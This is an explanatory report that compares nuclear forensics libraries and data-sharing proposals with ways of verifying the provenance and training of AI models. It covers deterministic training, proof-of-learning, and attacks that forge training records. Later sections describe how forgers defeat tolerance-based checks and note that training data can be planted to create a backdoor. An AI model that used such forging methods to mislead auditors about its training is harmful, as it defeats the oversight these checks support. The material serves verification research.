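Investigators compare an unknown item with a reference library, which consists of data on known items and the expertise to interpret it. A national nuclear forensics library covers the nuclear and other radioactive material that one state produces, uses or stores. Its experts may include reactor physicists, geochemists and statisticians.

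Much of the data already exists because companies and regulators collected it for other reasons, as with accounting records, import and export certificates, and factories' quality checks. A state can gather everything in one database or leave it with the bodies that hold it. It can also keep an archive of physical samples, often at the production sites. An archived sample is more useful than a record of it because a laboratory can later measure something that nobody thought to record.

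The IAEA describes three ways to use a library:

- **Comparison with a known sample.** Investigators compare the seized material with one archived sample or with a manufacturer's specification. Ideally, the same laboratory measures both by the same methods, but this is rarely possible for every measurement.
- **Comparison with a model.** If no suitable sample exists, specialists calculate what a given process should produce. For example, the isotopes in reactor fuel change as the reactor uses it up, and physicists can simulate this. In the IAEA's hypothetical case, the unknown uranium fits the calculated curve for one type of fuel but not another.
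- **Comparison with a population.** Investigators compare the material with many measurements of similar material, such as the trace elements in uranium concentrates from different plants. In the IAEA's example, the unknown sample could belong to either of two groups but is unlikely to belong to a third.

Cisco and VAIL made a population comparison when they looked for Qwen models among the nearest neighbours of NVIDIA's models.

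When investigators compare the material with known samples, the IAEA distinguishes four outcomes:

| Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| All measurable characteristics agree, within the measurement uncertainty | The material is consistent with the known material |
| Some agree | The two may be related, and may share an origin or a production history |
| None agree | The two are unlikely to be related |
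| The measurements are inconclusive | No assessment is possible |

An expert still has to judge how much weight to give a result. If the measurement uncertainty is larger than the differences between several known materials, the expert may be able to conclude only that one of them has gone missing, not which one.

### Why exclusion is often the firmer result

The IAEA warns that a finding of "consistent with our holdings" does not necessarily show where the material came from. Two countries may buy fuel from the same supplier or run reactors of the same design, so their material may look alike. Ko's comparison of LayerNorm weights had the same weakness.

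Investigators can exclude a possible source if they find one reliable difference between it and the sample. If radioactive decay shows that some uranium fuel is 30 years old, for example, a plant that opened 10 years ago can't have made it. Establishing origin from measurements alone is harder, because investigators would need data on every other possible source to rule them all out. The IAEA says that an examination often can't identify the origin definitively, but that excluding possible sources can still help an investigation.

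Exclusion can also go wrong. A state can rule out only the material it has on record, so if it has forgotten a batch, it could sincerely deny that the seized material is its own. Measurement error can also cause a false exclusion, and the risk grows with the number of characteristics compared, just as the risk of a false match grows with the size of a catalogue of models. If each of 20 independent characteristics has a 5% chance of appearing to differ when two materials are the same, the chance of at least one false difference is about 64%. One narrow mismatch among many measurements is therefore a poor reason to exclude a source, though a 20-year gap in age is a very good one.

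### The first Galaxy Serpent exercise

Between early 2013 and April 2014, 18 teams from around the world tested whether they could use a simple library to determine if seized material was theirs. The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, an informal association of government specialists, ran the exercise online, and the US State Department paid for it. Borgardt and Wong describe how it worked in *Galaxy Serpent*.

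The organisers used published measurements of spent fuel from 14 commercial reactors in Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and hid the reactors' identities by naming them after moons of Saturn. Each of the five rounds had three or four teams. Each team received data on three reactors and had three to four weeks to turn it into a model library. The teams then received measurements from a hypothetical seizure and had to say whether the material was consistent with any of their reactors, and how confident they were.

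The published data had no error ranges, so the organisers added them, using the scientific literature and expert judgement. Without these ranges, a team could not have told whether a small difference mattered. To create the data for each simulated seizure, the organisers modelled how the isotopes in a real fuel rod changed with use, calculated values for a point that nobody had measured, and added random noise, so no team could solve the problem by finding the same numbers in its files.

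All the teams in a round received the same seizure, and only one of them held data on the reactor it came from. In the first round, for example, the fuel came from a reactor called Iapetus, whose data was in the Canadian team's library. The correct answer for the other three teams was that the material was not theirs.

About 75% of the teams reported findings consistent with the true origin, and the rest did not finish. Borgardt and Wong report that even a basic library was useful, though more sophisticated ones often gave a more precise answer. Several teams reached the same conclusion by two independent methods.

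This is encouraging but not strong evidence of accuracy. Seventy-five per cent of 18 teams is 13 or 14. By the same kind of 95% interval as in *CertClaim*, no errors in 14 attempts is compatible with a true error rate as high as 23%. "Not ours" was also the right answer for 13 of the 18 teams, so a team could have done well by always giving it. Borgardt and Wong don't give separate results for the five teams that held the true source, which had the harder task of recognising it.

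The exercise was also easier than a real case because it involved only one class of material and the teams had weeks to work on it. But many teams found it hard to state their confidence because their data covered so few reactors and was so incomplete.

The organisers chose public data so that no team would have to use its own country's, which means the exercise did not test whether states would share anything. Teams could discuss their methods in an anonymous online forum, but few did. Borgardt and Wong attribute this mainly to the teams working at different paces, and suggest that the sensitivity of the subject may also have contributed.

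Schwantes, El-Jaby and colleagues report in *Twenty Years of Collaborative Materials & Galaxy Serpent Exercises* (2020) that the second Galaxy Serpent exercise dealt with radioactive sources and the third with uranium ore concentrates, and that each material needed different methods. *Results from the third Galaxy Serpent tabletop exercise* describes a more realistic problem, in which the synthetic data had gaps and the teams had to compare three seized samples with one another as well as with their libraries.

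The same working group also sends real nuclear material to laboratories for analysis, and had completed six such exercises by June 2019. It publishes a summary of the results but keeps each laboratory's results confidential. This lets outsiders learn how well the methods work without embarrassing a laboratory that made a mistake.

### The 2006 proposal for an international data bank

A national library can't identify another country's material, so in 2006 three American specialists, Michael May, Jay Davis and Raymond Jeanloz, proposed an international data bank. They were thinking of a terrorist nuclear explosion, after which governments would urgently need to know where the material came from and whether more was missing. Terrorists can't make weapons-grade material themselves, so they would have to buy or steal it from a state's stocks. The three hoped that a credible way to trace it would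 deter governments from supplying it and encourage them to guard it better.

*Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report by the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, took up the proposal and described the databases of the time. A European Union institute in Karlsruhe had built a small one with a Russian institute. The IAEA had another, but it covered only material under international inspection and was subject to confidentiality agreements with member states. The United States had several, some classified and others subject to non-disclosure agreements.

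The proposed data bank would have combined data, physical samples and agreed methods of analysis. It had several disclosure tiers, which are levels of access defined by who may see what, for what purpose and under what conditions:

| What the data bank would offer | Who would have access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Data that don't reveal how weapons are made, such as some isotope measurements | The public | None |
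| Classified data | A small group of vetted analysts | In an emergency, under rules agreed beforehand |
| Small deposited samples, of about a gram or less | Laboratories working under an international body such as the IAEA | To check the data or make further measurements |
| Samples too secret to deposit | Inspectors | On demand, in circumstances agreed beforehand, such as after a terrorist nuclear explosion |

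The last tier was modeled on the challenge inspections, or inspections on demand, that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. For the classified data, May, Davis and Jeanloz recommended hashing. The data bank would turn its measurements into digests, and analysts would compare these with digests of measurements from the seized material or the debris.

Only vetted analysts could consult the classified part of the reference data, and only in an emergency. This arrangement works only if states agree in advance on the analysts, the rules and what counts as an emergency.

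### Central or distributed storage, and four obstacles

May chaired the group that wrote the 2008 report and Davis was a member, so the report is a fuller version of the same idea, not an independent endorsement. The group wanted the database to include as many analysed samples from as many countries as possible, and to record how and where states produced and stored their material.

APS and AAAS considered two ways to store the reference data: the IAEA could hold it centrally, or several countries could each hold a part. The IAEA already collected similar data for its inspections, and could obtain authentic samples and check that the collection was complete, but only for civil material under its inspection. Governments would have to broaden its mandate. Dividing the data among countries might ease their worries about intelligence secrets, but it would cause delays in an emergency unless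 they had practised working together in realistic exercises.

The report discusses four obstacles to any such database and offers a reply to each.

**Commercial secrecy.** The exact composition of nuclear fuel, including the impurities that manufacturers add, is valuable to competitors. APS and AAAS reply that companies could deposit the data or agree in advance to release it in specified circumstances. Companies that kept the data would still have to describe it in enough detail for others to agree on methods and rehearse the release. This seems workable, because companies already give the IAEA some of this information on condition that the agency does not share it.

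Because of classification, governments are least willing to share data on weapons material, which would interest terrorists most. Proponents of a shared database reply that it can include isotope measurements without revealing a weapon's design, and that hashing and challenge inspections can protect the rest of the data. The American Physical Society (APS) and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) concede that political agreement is likely to be the main difficulty, whatever technical protections are used.

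The report suggests several incentives for states to cooperate. States that took part would have a say in deciding who was responsible for an attack and would be less likely to be blamed by mistake. Countries that export nuclear technology could require their customers to join. If most states joined, those that refused would attract suspicion. But APS and AAAS note that a legitimate reason for secrecy can hide an illegitimate one, and that partial cooperation may be hard to detect. A state that submitted nine of its ten types of plutonium would look much like one that had only nine, just as a developer who hashes eight of nine shards appears to have hashed them all.

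**Spoofing.** A state might submit altered samples, or terrorists might mix materials from different sources to confuse investigators. APS and AAAS reply that laboratories can often detect this, as when inspectors discovered that North Korea had mixed plutonium from different rounds of reprocessing. Faking a sample is also expensive, involves more people who might talk, and may reveal something about the state that did it. These arguments apply to physical samples, but a number in a database is easy to change, which is one reason the proposal included samples to check the data against.

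APS and AAAS conclude that technical measures can meet the objections and that the remaining problem is political. The hashing proposal suggests that designing those measures was harder than they thought.

### Hashing noisy measurements

Neither the 2006 proposal nor the 2008 report tests hashing on real measurements. The following analysis uses invented numbers to show why hashing measurements would be difficult.

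Suppose that a state's database gives the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in some reactor fuel as 0.04512. Police later seize a piece of the same fuel, and another laboratory measures 0.04515. An expert would see that the values are almost the same, but a hash function produces unrelated digests for them, so the query would find no match. APS and AAAS say that the comparison is straightforward if the database stores its information in a predetermined format, but a format only standardizes how laboratories write their measurements, which can still differ slightly.

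Rounding makes close measurements more likely to match, but it also makes the values easier to guess. According to the IAEA, fresh fuel for most commercial reactors contains between 3% and 5% uranium-235, or a ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 between about 0.0309 and 0.0526. The table shows how many rounded values fit in that range and how often two measurements that differ by 0.00003 would round to the same value.

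| Decimal places kept | Possible values | Chance that the two measurements round alike |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,171 | 0% |
| 4 | 218 | 70% |
| 3 | 23 | 97% |

Even with five decimal places, a curious analyst could hash every possible value in a fraction of a second and find the one that produced the digest in the database. Rounding to four places would leave only 218 values to try, and the two values in this example still wouldn't match, because 0.04512 rounds to 0.0451 and 0.04515 to 0.0452.

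Adding a secret random number before hashing, as a developer can do with shards of training data, would stop outsiders from guessing. But the analyst needs the same number to make the query, and could still guess. To prevent this, a trusted party would have to run the queries and limit the number per analyst.

Hashing many measurements together works better, because ten independent ratios with 218 possible values each would give about 2 × 10²³ combinations, too many to try. All ten would round to the same values only about 3% of the time, but the analyst could also try the values just above and below each one. That requires 3¹⁰, or 59,049, digests, which a computer can produce almost instantly.

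But the isotopes in spent fuel change together as a reactor uses it up, and the teams in Galaxy Serpent relied on this to tell reactors apart. Someone who knows the type of reactor could simulate the process and try only the plausible combinations. A combined digest also changes completely if any measurement is missing or wrong, so the query can't distinguish material that agrees on nine of ten characteristics from material that agrees on none, although the IAEA treats these as different outcomes.

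Hashing could still stop states from secretly altering their records after an explosion, if each state published a digest of them in advance. To compare samples with those records, the data bank would need a method that can handle approximate values, as some modern private-query methods can.

### Asking another state instead

In practice, libraries have remained national. A June 2011 paper by two American specialists proposed a framework of national libraries and international directories. ENEA, Italy's energy research agency, lists the paper among the documents its team used in a later exercise. Under the IAEA's 2018 guide, each state decides whether to build a library, how to organise it and whether to share information from it. No state has to disclose sensitive or proprietary information. The guide does not describe a shared international data bank.

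A state that can't identify seized material can simply ask another state for help. The IAEA gives three examples of what it might ask:

- whether the material is consistent with any that the other state has used, produced, stored or transported,
- whether laboratories can compare it with samples in the other state,
- whether the other state's experts can help with the examination.

The first request resembles a membership query, which checks whether an item is in a dataset and returns yes or no. Here, though, the answer is a judgement of similarity, and a "yes" doesn't establish origin. The asking state sends its measurements to the library, the other state's experts make the comparison, and only the conclusion comes back. This avoids most of the obstacles that APS and AAAS listed, because the other state doesn't have to deposit any data or samples, declassify anything or agree on a common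 database.

The disadvantage is that the asking state has to trust the answer. A government that has lost weapons material has a strong motive to deny that the material is its own, and the asking state can't check this without access to the library or its samples. An honest answer may also be wrong if the library is incomplete. The request also reveals what investigators have found, possibly to the government responsible.

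The state that answers also takes a risk, because enough answers can reveal what is in its library. Suppose it says "consistent" whenever a submitted uranium ratio is within 0.0005 of one in the library. An asker could invent 22 measurements, spaced evenly across the range for ordinary reactor fuel, and learn roughly which compositions the library contains. A careful state would therefore ask for evidence of a real seizure and count the questions it receives.

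Asking is also slower than searching a database. The delay may be acceptable when police have seized a few grams of uranium, but less so after an explosion. The IAEA suggests that states decide in advance how to handle such requests. They can use official channels, including international police organisations, or existing informal arrangements.

### What has changed since 2008

The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), a review of the American programme, shows that sharing is hard even within one government. An earlier National Academies report found in 2010 that some US agencies did not share their databases with one another. By 2021, the committee saw some progress on sharing classified information but concluded that more was needed.

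The committee called it a mistake to assume, as officials repeatedly told it, that "the walls would come down" in an emergency. It recommended that agencies plan how to get past the barriers and rehearse the plan on the real systems, using dummy data and people who don't normally have access. Rehearsals would reveal practical problems, such as an analyst who has legal permission to see a file but no account on the computer that holds it.

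The committee also mentioned two ways to disclose less. One, which officials already discussed, was to divide a document with a "tear line" and share only the less sensitive part. The other was privacy-protecting queries, which the committee described as the digital equivalent. It said these might be useful, for instance to let people train on real classified systems without seeing the contents, but did not report that any agency was using them.

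The National Academies were also less ambitious about coverage than APS and AAAS. They called a comprehensive worldwide set of nuclear materials "impossible and unnecessary". They proposed an American programme to collect foreign materials made by a range of production methods, so that scientists could better predict the characteristics of unfamiliar material. This would make comparisons with models more useful where samples are lacking and reduce dependence on other states' cooperation, though a prediction is weaker evidence than a sample from the actual plant.

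Guidance on secrecy has become more detailed. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015) focused on confidentiality but also covered the accuracy and availability of information. A draft replacement, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), gives accuracy and availability more weight, because a falsified record or one that nobody can open in an emergency may do more harm than a leak. The draft is mainly about protecting civil facilities and materials, but states can also apply it to material that has gone missing.

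The draft's basic rule is "need to know", under which people get access only to the information their work requires. Its example classification scheme has three levels, "restricted", "confidential" and "secret", based on how much damage a disclosure would cause. A document can also carry a caveat that limits who can receive it, such as "no further distribution" or "not releasable to foreign nationals".

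The draft doesn't treat whole subjects as secret. For most subjects, it gives examples of information that is typically public and of more detailed information that a state might protect:

| Subject | Typically public | Potentially sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material that a site can't account for | The annual total for the site | Details of an investigation into a particular loss |
| Measurement accuracy | The accuracy of standard laboratory techniques | The size of loss that would set off an alarm at a particular facility |
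| Radioactive waste | Where it is stored, and total quantities | What a specific building contains |
| Security exercises | That an exercise took place | The scenario and the results |

Combining records can make them more sensitive, since facts that are harmless separately may help a thief when put together. For example, the 2018 guide suggests that a forensics library record each material's composition alongside the name and address of whoever holds it. An investigator needs the composition first and may need the address only after finding a match, so a state could assign the two to different disclosure tiers.

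The IAEA's draft recommends that states sharing information agree that the recipient will protect it as the originating state requires. The agreement should take into account any freedom-of-information law that could force the recipient to publish the information. The draft also warns that people sometimes obtain sensitive information by sending similar requests to an organisation's different offices, and it recommends handling all requests through one office where possible. This would also help a state notice someone submitting invented measurements to work out what its nuclear forensics library contains.

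According to the draft, secrecy has drawbacks. Withholding design information from engineers can make a facility less safe, and sharing news of a security incident may prevent more harm than it risks. But an organisation can relax a document's classification later, whereas tightening it may achieve nothing once the document has circulated.

In *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, StJohn-Green and a co-author criticise the older approach for treating a secret document like nuclear material, which is secure as long as it stays in the safe. A thief can copy a document without removing it, and someone who never sees it may be able to reconstruct its contents from public fragments. They argue that large language models have made this reconstruction easier.

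## Why AI training cannot be checked the way physical material can

Model weights, like secret documents, can leak through copying while the originals stay in place. This is one of several differences between weights and uranium, most of which make it harder to establish where a model came from.

| Property | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Radioactive decay dates the last purification | The numbers don't change with time |
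| Copying | Impossible, so stolen material is missing from somewhere | Exact, and the original stays in place |
| Disguise | Takes scarce material, a laboratory and skilled people | Takes a short training run |
| Repeating the process | Gives very similar material | Usually gives different weights |
| Comparing two samples | Limited by measurement error | Exact to the last bit |

### Age, custody and disguise

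The example of the 30-year-old fuel, which can't have come from a plant that opened 10 years ago, relies on radioactive decay. Uranium-234 slowly turns into thorium-230. Purifying uranium removes the thorium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After 30 years there are about 85 atoms of thorium-230 for every million atoms of uranium-234, compared with 28 after 10 years. The IAEA says that this kind of dating generally works only for fairly pure material, typically from the later stages of the fuel cycle. Any thorium left after purification would make the uranium look older than it is.

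An investigator can date uranium even if nobody prepared for it, but model weights don't show when they were trained, and anyone can edit the date on a file. The facts a model has learned show only the earliest date its training could have ended. If its answers reflect the result of an election, training ended after the result came out. If they don't, the developer may still have trained it last week on old text. A digest sets a latest possible date, but only if someone published it at the time.

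Stolen nuclear material is missing from somewhere, so an inventory can reveal the theft, although inventories are imperfect. APS and AAAS reported in 2008 that governments had intercepted more than 17 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 400 grams of plutonium in 15 years, probably a small fraction of what was on the black market. When someone copies a model, the developer's file stays where it was, with the same digest, so the weights hold no trace of the copying, though access logs may. Investigators who seize a copy can record its digest and later prove that nobody has altered it since, but they can't tell how many other copies exist.

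Disguising nuclear material is also harder than disguising a model. Changing the isotopic mix of plutonium requires other plutonium, a suitable laboratory and people who can handle the material safely. APS and AAAS call machining and assembling such material "anything but routine", and note that so few people have the skills that this helps investigators. One person with a rented graphics processor can fine-tune a stolen model or rearrange its neurons. Some fingerprints survive these changes, but trying them costs little and may leave no evidence other than a bill for computing time.

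### Why a repeated run gives different weights

Specialists can compare seized nuclear fuel with a simulation because a reactor of a given design, operated in a given way, produces much the same mix of isotopes each time. AI training is less predictable, and a developer who repeats a run with the same code, data and settings will usually get different weights, mainly because of rounding.

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, a common format in scientific computing, keeps about 16. Adding 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1 in double precision gives an answer that depends on the order:

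- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

In the second line, the exact value in brackets is −9,999,999,999,999,999. At this size, double precision can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds the value to −10¹⁶ and the 1 disappears. AI developers usually train with less precise formats, where this happens with much smaller numbers. For example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256 in bfloat16, a popular 16-bit format.

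Every training step involves an enormous number of long sums, which graphics processors compute in parallel. A chip may split one sum across thousands of lanes and then combine the partial results. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that different chips split the work differently, so they round at different points and get slightly different totals.

The same chip can also produce different results when it repeats a calculation. Some routines add partial results in whatever order they finish. Training software may also time several versions of a routine and pick the fastest, and that choice can change from one run to the next. *DASH* (2026) reports a test that repeated one calculation of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, ten times on identical input. The results differed by about 0.0001 with ordinary routines and were identical with deterministic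 ones, which always add in the same order.

Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *CertiSum* that splitting a model across four graphics processors instead of two also changed some of its predictions before any training had taken place. With a 4-bit format called MXFP4, 18 times as many predictions changed as with bfloat16. This is a problem for auditors because developers are adopting 4-bit formats to save money.

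Each error is tiny, but every step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the errors build up. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in effects this small produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model can fail on examples it used to get right.

Repeating a run becomes harder over time. A new version of a software library may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding, and the original chips may no longer be available. If the developer recorded the dataset as a list of web addresses, some of the pages will have changed or vanished, which can affect the model far more than rounding does. A digest of the original data would reveal that the data had changed but couldn't restore the original pages.

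An auditor who retrains a model and gets different weights can't tell whether the developer lied about how the model was trained or the computers rounded differently.

### Training that gives the same weights on any machine

Developers can remove these differences by designing the training software to do so, and work in 2025 and 2026 has made this much more practical. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, getting it on different kinds of machine as well. Determinism is enough for a developer checking its own work, but an outside auditor will often have different hardware and so need reproducibility.

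Large companies already have commercial reasons to want determinism. It makes faults easier to find, and it helps with reinforcement learning, in which one program generates a model's answers and another uses them to improve the model. If the two programs round differently, they calculate different probabilities for the same answer, which makes training less effective. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it made its routines for training and running models deterministic with little loss of speed. They are also batch-invariant, which means the answer to one user's request doesn't depend on which other requests the computer processes at the same time.

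*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an earlier batch-invariant routine that gave identical answers in 1,000 repeated runs but reduced speed by about 61.5%. A second team cut the slowdown to about 34%. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that adds numbers in a fixed, tree-shaped order, so that a model also gives identical answers regardless of how many processors share the work.

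OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026, was the first language model designed so that outsiders could check every step of its training on their own hardware. It has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn had to deal with several sources of variation besides the order of addition:

| Source of variation | What goes wrong | Gensyn's remedy |
|---|---|---|
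| Sums | Different chips add in different orders | Use one fixed order on every chip |
| Multiplying two numbers and adding a third | Some programs round once, others twice | Always round twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Apple's graphics chips turn them into zero, while others keep them | Turn them into zero on every chip |
| Random numbers | Different chips produce different numbers from the same seed | Calculate each number from the seed and its position in the sequence |
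| Order of the training data | It changes with the number of processors | Fix one order first, then divide up the work |

Training took 80,957 steps on 48 NVIDIA H100 processors. Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint from every 100 steps, and took a digest of the training state at every step. An auditor can load a checkpoint, do the work of all 48 processors one after another on a single machine, and compare the resulting digest with the published one. The machine can be an ordinary computer with an Intel-type or ARM processor, an Apple computer, or one with a consumer NVIDIA card.

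Checking the whole run this way on a single H100 would take about 1,334 days (27.8 days of training × 48), or more than three and a half years. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. The guarantee applies only to the steps that someone has checked.

Reproducible training is also much slower. The reproducible software took 5.2 times as long as ordinary, well-optimised software on the full cluster, and 6.8 times as long on a single eight-processor machine. Adding the digests took about six more seconds per step, which raises the full-cluster figure to about 6.7 times. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and the model averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with OLMo's 31.9.

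Rhyner and colleagues have since found a much more efficient method for 4-bit training. It works because the order of addition affects the result only if the computer has to round. Chips usually add up the products of 4-bit numbers in single precision, which represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly. The products are whole-number multiples of a common unit, so if their sizes add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no partial sum needs rounding and every order gives the same answer. In the researchers' training data, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results met this condition.

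The CertiSum system checks the condition using statistics collected while converting numbers to 4 bits. It keeps the chip's fast result when the check succeeds and otherwise does the sum exactly by a slower method. For some parts of training, where the check rarely succeeds, it goes straight to the slower method. In a 200-step test, it produced identical training states for an 8-billion-parameter model on AMD and NVIDIA chips. The test was tiny compared with a full training run, but exact arithmetic should not drift as a run gets longer.

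Rhyner and colleagues also compiled a table of overheads that others had reported, including those for Megatron Core, widely used training software from NVIDIA. The percentages come from different models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | What stays identical | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Repeated training runs with an unchanged set-up | 2% |
| Tree-based addition | A model's answers, however many processors share the work | 22–63% |
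| CertiSum | Training on AMD or NVIDIA chips, however the developer divides the work | 12–61% with larger inputs, 15–77% with smaller ones |
| OPEN-1B | Training on ordinary processors and on NVIDIA or Apple graphics chips | 420–580% |

Auditors who replay every training step can detect undeclared data, which a signed record can't reveal. A developer who trained on nine shards but declared eight could not reproduce the published weights from those eight. Exact replay could also have settled whether Solar Open started from random weights. OPEN-1B's starting weights are generated from a short published seed, so anyone can recompute them, and no seed that short could encode another company's model.

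To check a training run directly, an auditor must see the training data and the checkpoints, which most companies keep private. Balan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recent advances had made it feasible to prove cryptographically, without revealing the data, that training was carried out correctly. But *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still describes a proof of the full process as requiring too much computation to be practical for large language models. It proposes a less demanding test in which the developer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses text to try on them. Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations that the benchmark covered. The computation required doesn't grow with the length of the training run, because the test examines only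 the finished model.

### Checking only part of a run

Before anyone could replay training exactly, researchers tried to check it approximately. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way for developers to show that they had done the work of training a model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe the procedure:

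1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records the settings and the examples used at each step.
2. The verifier picks some of the steps, loads the checkpoint before each one and repeats the training.
3. The verifier measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next saved checkpoint.
4. If the distance is no larger than the usual noise from hardware, the verifier accepts the step.

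The idea was that a thief who has only the final weights can't easily invent a believable series of training steps leading to them. Errors build up over a whole run, so training from scratch is unlikely to reach the same weights, but an honest developer can closely reproduce single steps.

The tolerance in step 4 turned out to be a weakness. For example, if a forged record had checkpoints so close together that neighbours differed by less than the tolerance, every step would pass, whatever data the forger listed. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that a forger could construct a false record, often with smaller errors and fewer resources than earlier attacks. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented attacks that always defeat the proposed check. It also concluded that proving any such check secure would require solving open problems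 in the theory of learning.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, which aims to show what a model trained on. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript and the checkpoints. The verifier replays a few segments and measures how far the resulting weights differ from the reported checkpoints. It divides each difference by the distance the weights moved in that segment, which makes it harder to cheat with closely spaced checkpoints. Because replay takes a lot of computation, the verifier uses less demanding tests on all the segments, such as whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the listed examples. The protocol also fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the developer can't choose them to suit a false record.

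These tests caught the attacks known at the time, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the researchers had tried them only against single attacks, not combinations. It also lists two unsolved problems, making such proofs practical for the largest models and securing them against a determined cheat.

Later proposals changed what the verifier checks. *PoTS* (2025) calls proof-of-learning impractical for large language models and has an auditor check training steps during the run. The auditor examines how sensitive the model's final layer is to small changes in its input, which can reveal hidden training data meant to plant a backdoor. The check made the attack much less successful, even when up to 10% of the data contained the backdoor's trigger. *PoLO* (2025) replaces replay with a chain of watermarks. At each stage of training, the developer puts a watermark derived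 from the previous stage's watermark into the model, and the verifier checks the chain. Attacks on replay no longer apply, but the chain provides no evidence of which data the developer used.

Approximate checks and spot checks are not enough to show that a developer hid nothing, because a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Donaghy and colleagues stress. If a developer tampers with one of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, an auditor who replays 1,000 steps at random has a 1.2% chance of picking it. If the developer tampers with 100 steps, the chance of picking at least one is 71%. Exact replay removes the tolerance that made the early methods easy to fool, but auditors can still miss a small deception unless they check every step between them.

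### When different data give the same weights

The disputes over proof-of-learning mostly concerned people who falsely claimed to have done the training. Thudi and colleagues considered a developer who did train the model but wants to deny having used a particular example, perhaps because its owner has demanded that the developer delete it. They showed that the developer may be able to replace the example in the record without changing the weights.

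Different examples can produce the same weight update because each training step uses the average gradient of a minibatch, a small group of examples. Suppose, for simplicity, that a gradient is a single number. A minibatch whose two examples have gradients of 3 and 5 has an average of 4, and so does one with gradients of 1 and 7. Both change the weights by the same amount, so no one can tell from the weights which pair the developer used. Real gradients have as many numbers as the model has parameters, so an exact match is much harder to find, but a verifier that allows small differences will accept a close one.

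Thudi and colleagues call this forging. Let w be the weights before a step, w′ the saved weights after it, and g(w, B) the weights that training on minibatch B would produce. A minibatch B′ can replace the real one if g(w, B′) is within ε of w′, where ε is the verifier's tolerance. One dataset forges another if such replacements exist for every step of every possible training record.

They then proved that large minibatches make this likely. If σ² is the total variance of the updates from single examples, the chance that a minibatch of b examples gives an update more than ε from the average is at most σ²/(bε²). This chance approaches zero as b grows, so nearly all large minibatches produce nearly the same update and can be substituted for one another.

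The proof makes several assumptions:

- both datasets are random samples from the same source,
- each update is an average over a minibatch,
- the developer can choose the size of the minibatches and draw as many examples as necessary,
- the verifier's tolerance is greater than zero.

The third assumption is hard to meet. If σ is 1 and the tolerance ε is 0.001, the formula gives no guarantee unless a minibatch has more than a million examples, and a tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many. The theorem shows that forging is possible in principle for any tolerance above zero, but it doesn't show that a developer could forge a real training record.

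The experiments gave more reason to think forgery is possible, but only on a small scale. Thudi and colleagues used LeNet5, a small image classifier, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To remove one image from a training step, they drew random minibatches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the error was about 0.000001. With only 1,000 images to draw from, it was still below 0.0001.

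In one of three main replies, Baluta and colleagues argued that a verifier shouldn't accept any error, because the same software, hardware and seed should give exactly the same result. They proved that existing forging methods can't produce an exact match.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that a verifier often won't have the original hardware. They measured how much honest replay varies, using four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters. When they repeated a training step with LeNet, the resulting weights differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different type. In deterministic mode, the difference was zero on the same type but 10⁻⁶ on a different one. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing only one type would therefore reject an honest developer who had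 used a different type.

When the forger had to replace a whole minibatch, forging left errors at least 10,000 times larger than this noise with 32-bit or 16-bit floats, and 100 times larger with bfloat16. A verifier who had measured the noise carefully could easily detect these errors. Replacing one example in a minibatch of 100 was harder to detect. With bfloat16, the error was sometimes as small as the noise and sometimes about ten times larger. Forging also worked better when the model already predicted an example well, because such an example hardly affects the update.

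Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forging attacks are not stealthy, and their evidence is strong for whole minibatches. But developers of language models commonly use bfloat16 and minibatches of more than 1,000 sequences, and a developer facing a lawsuit may want to remove only a few documents. Forging came closest to succeeding under these conditions, and all the tested models were much smaller than modern language models.

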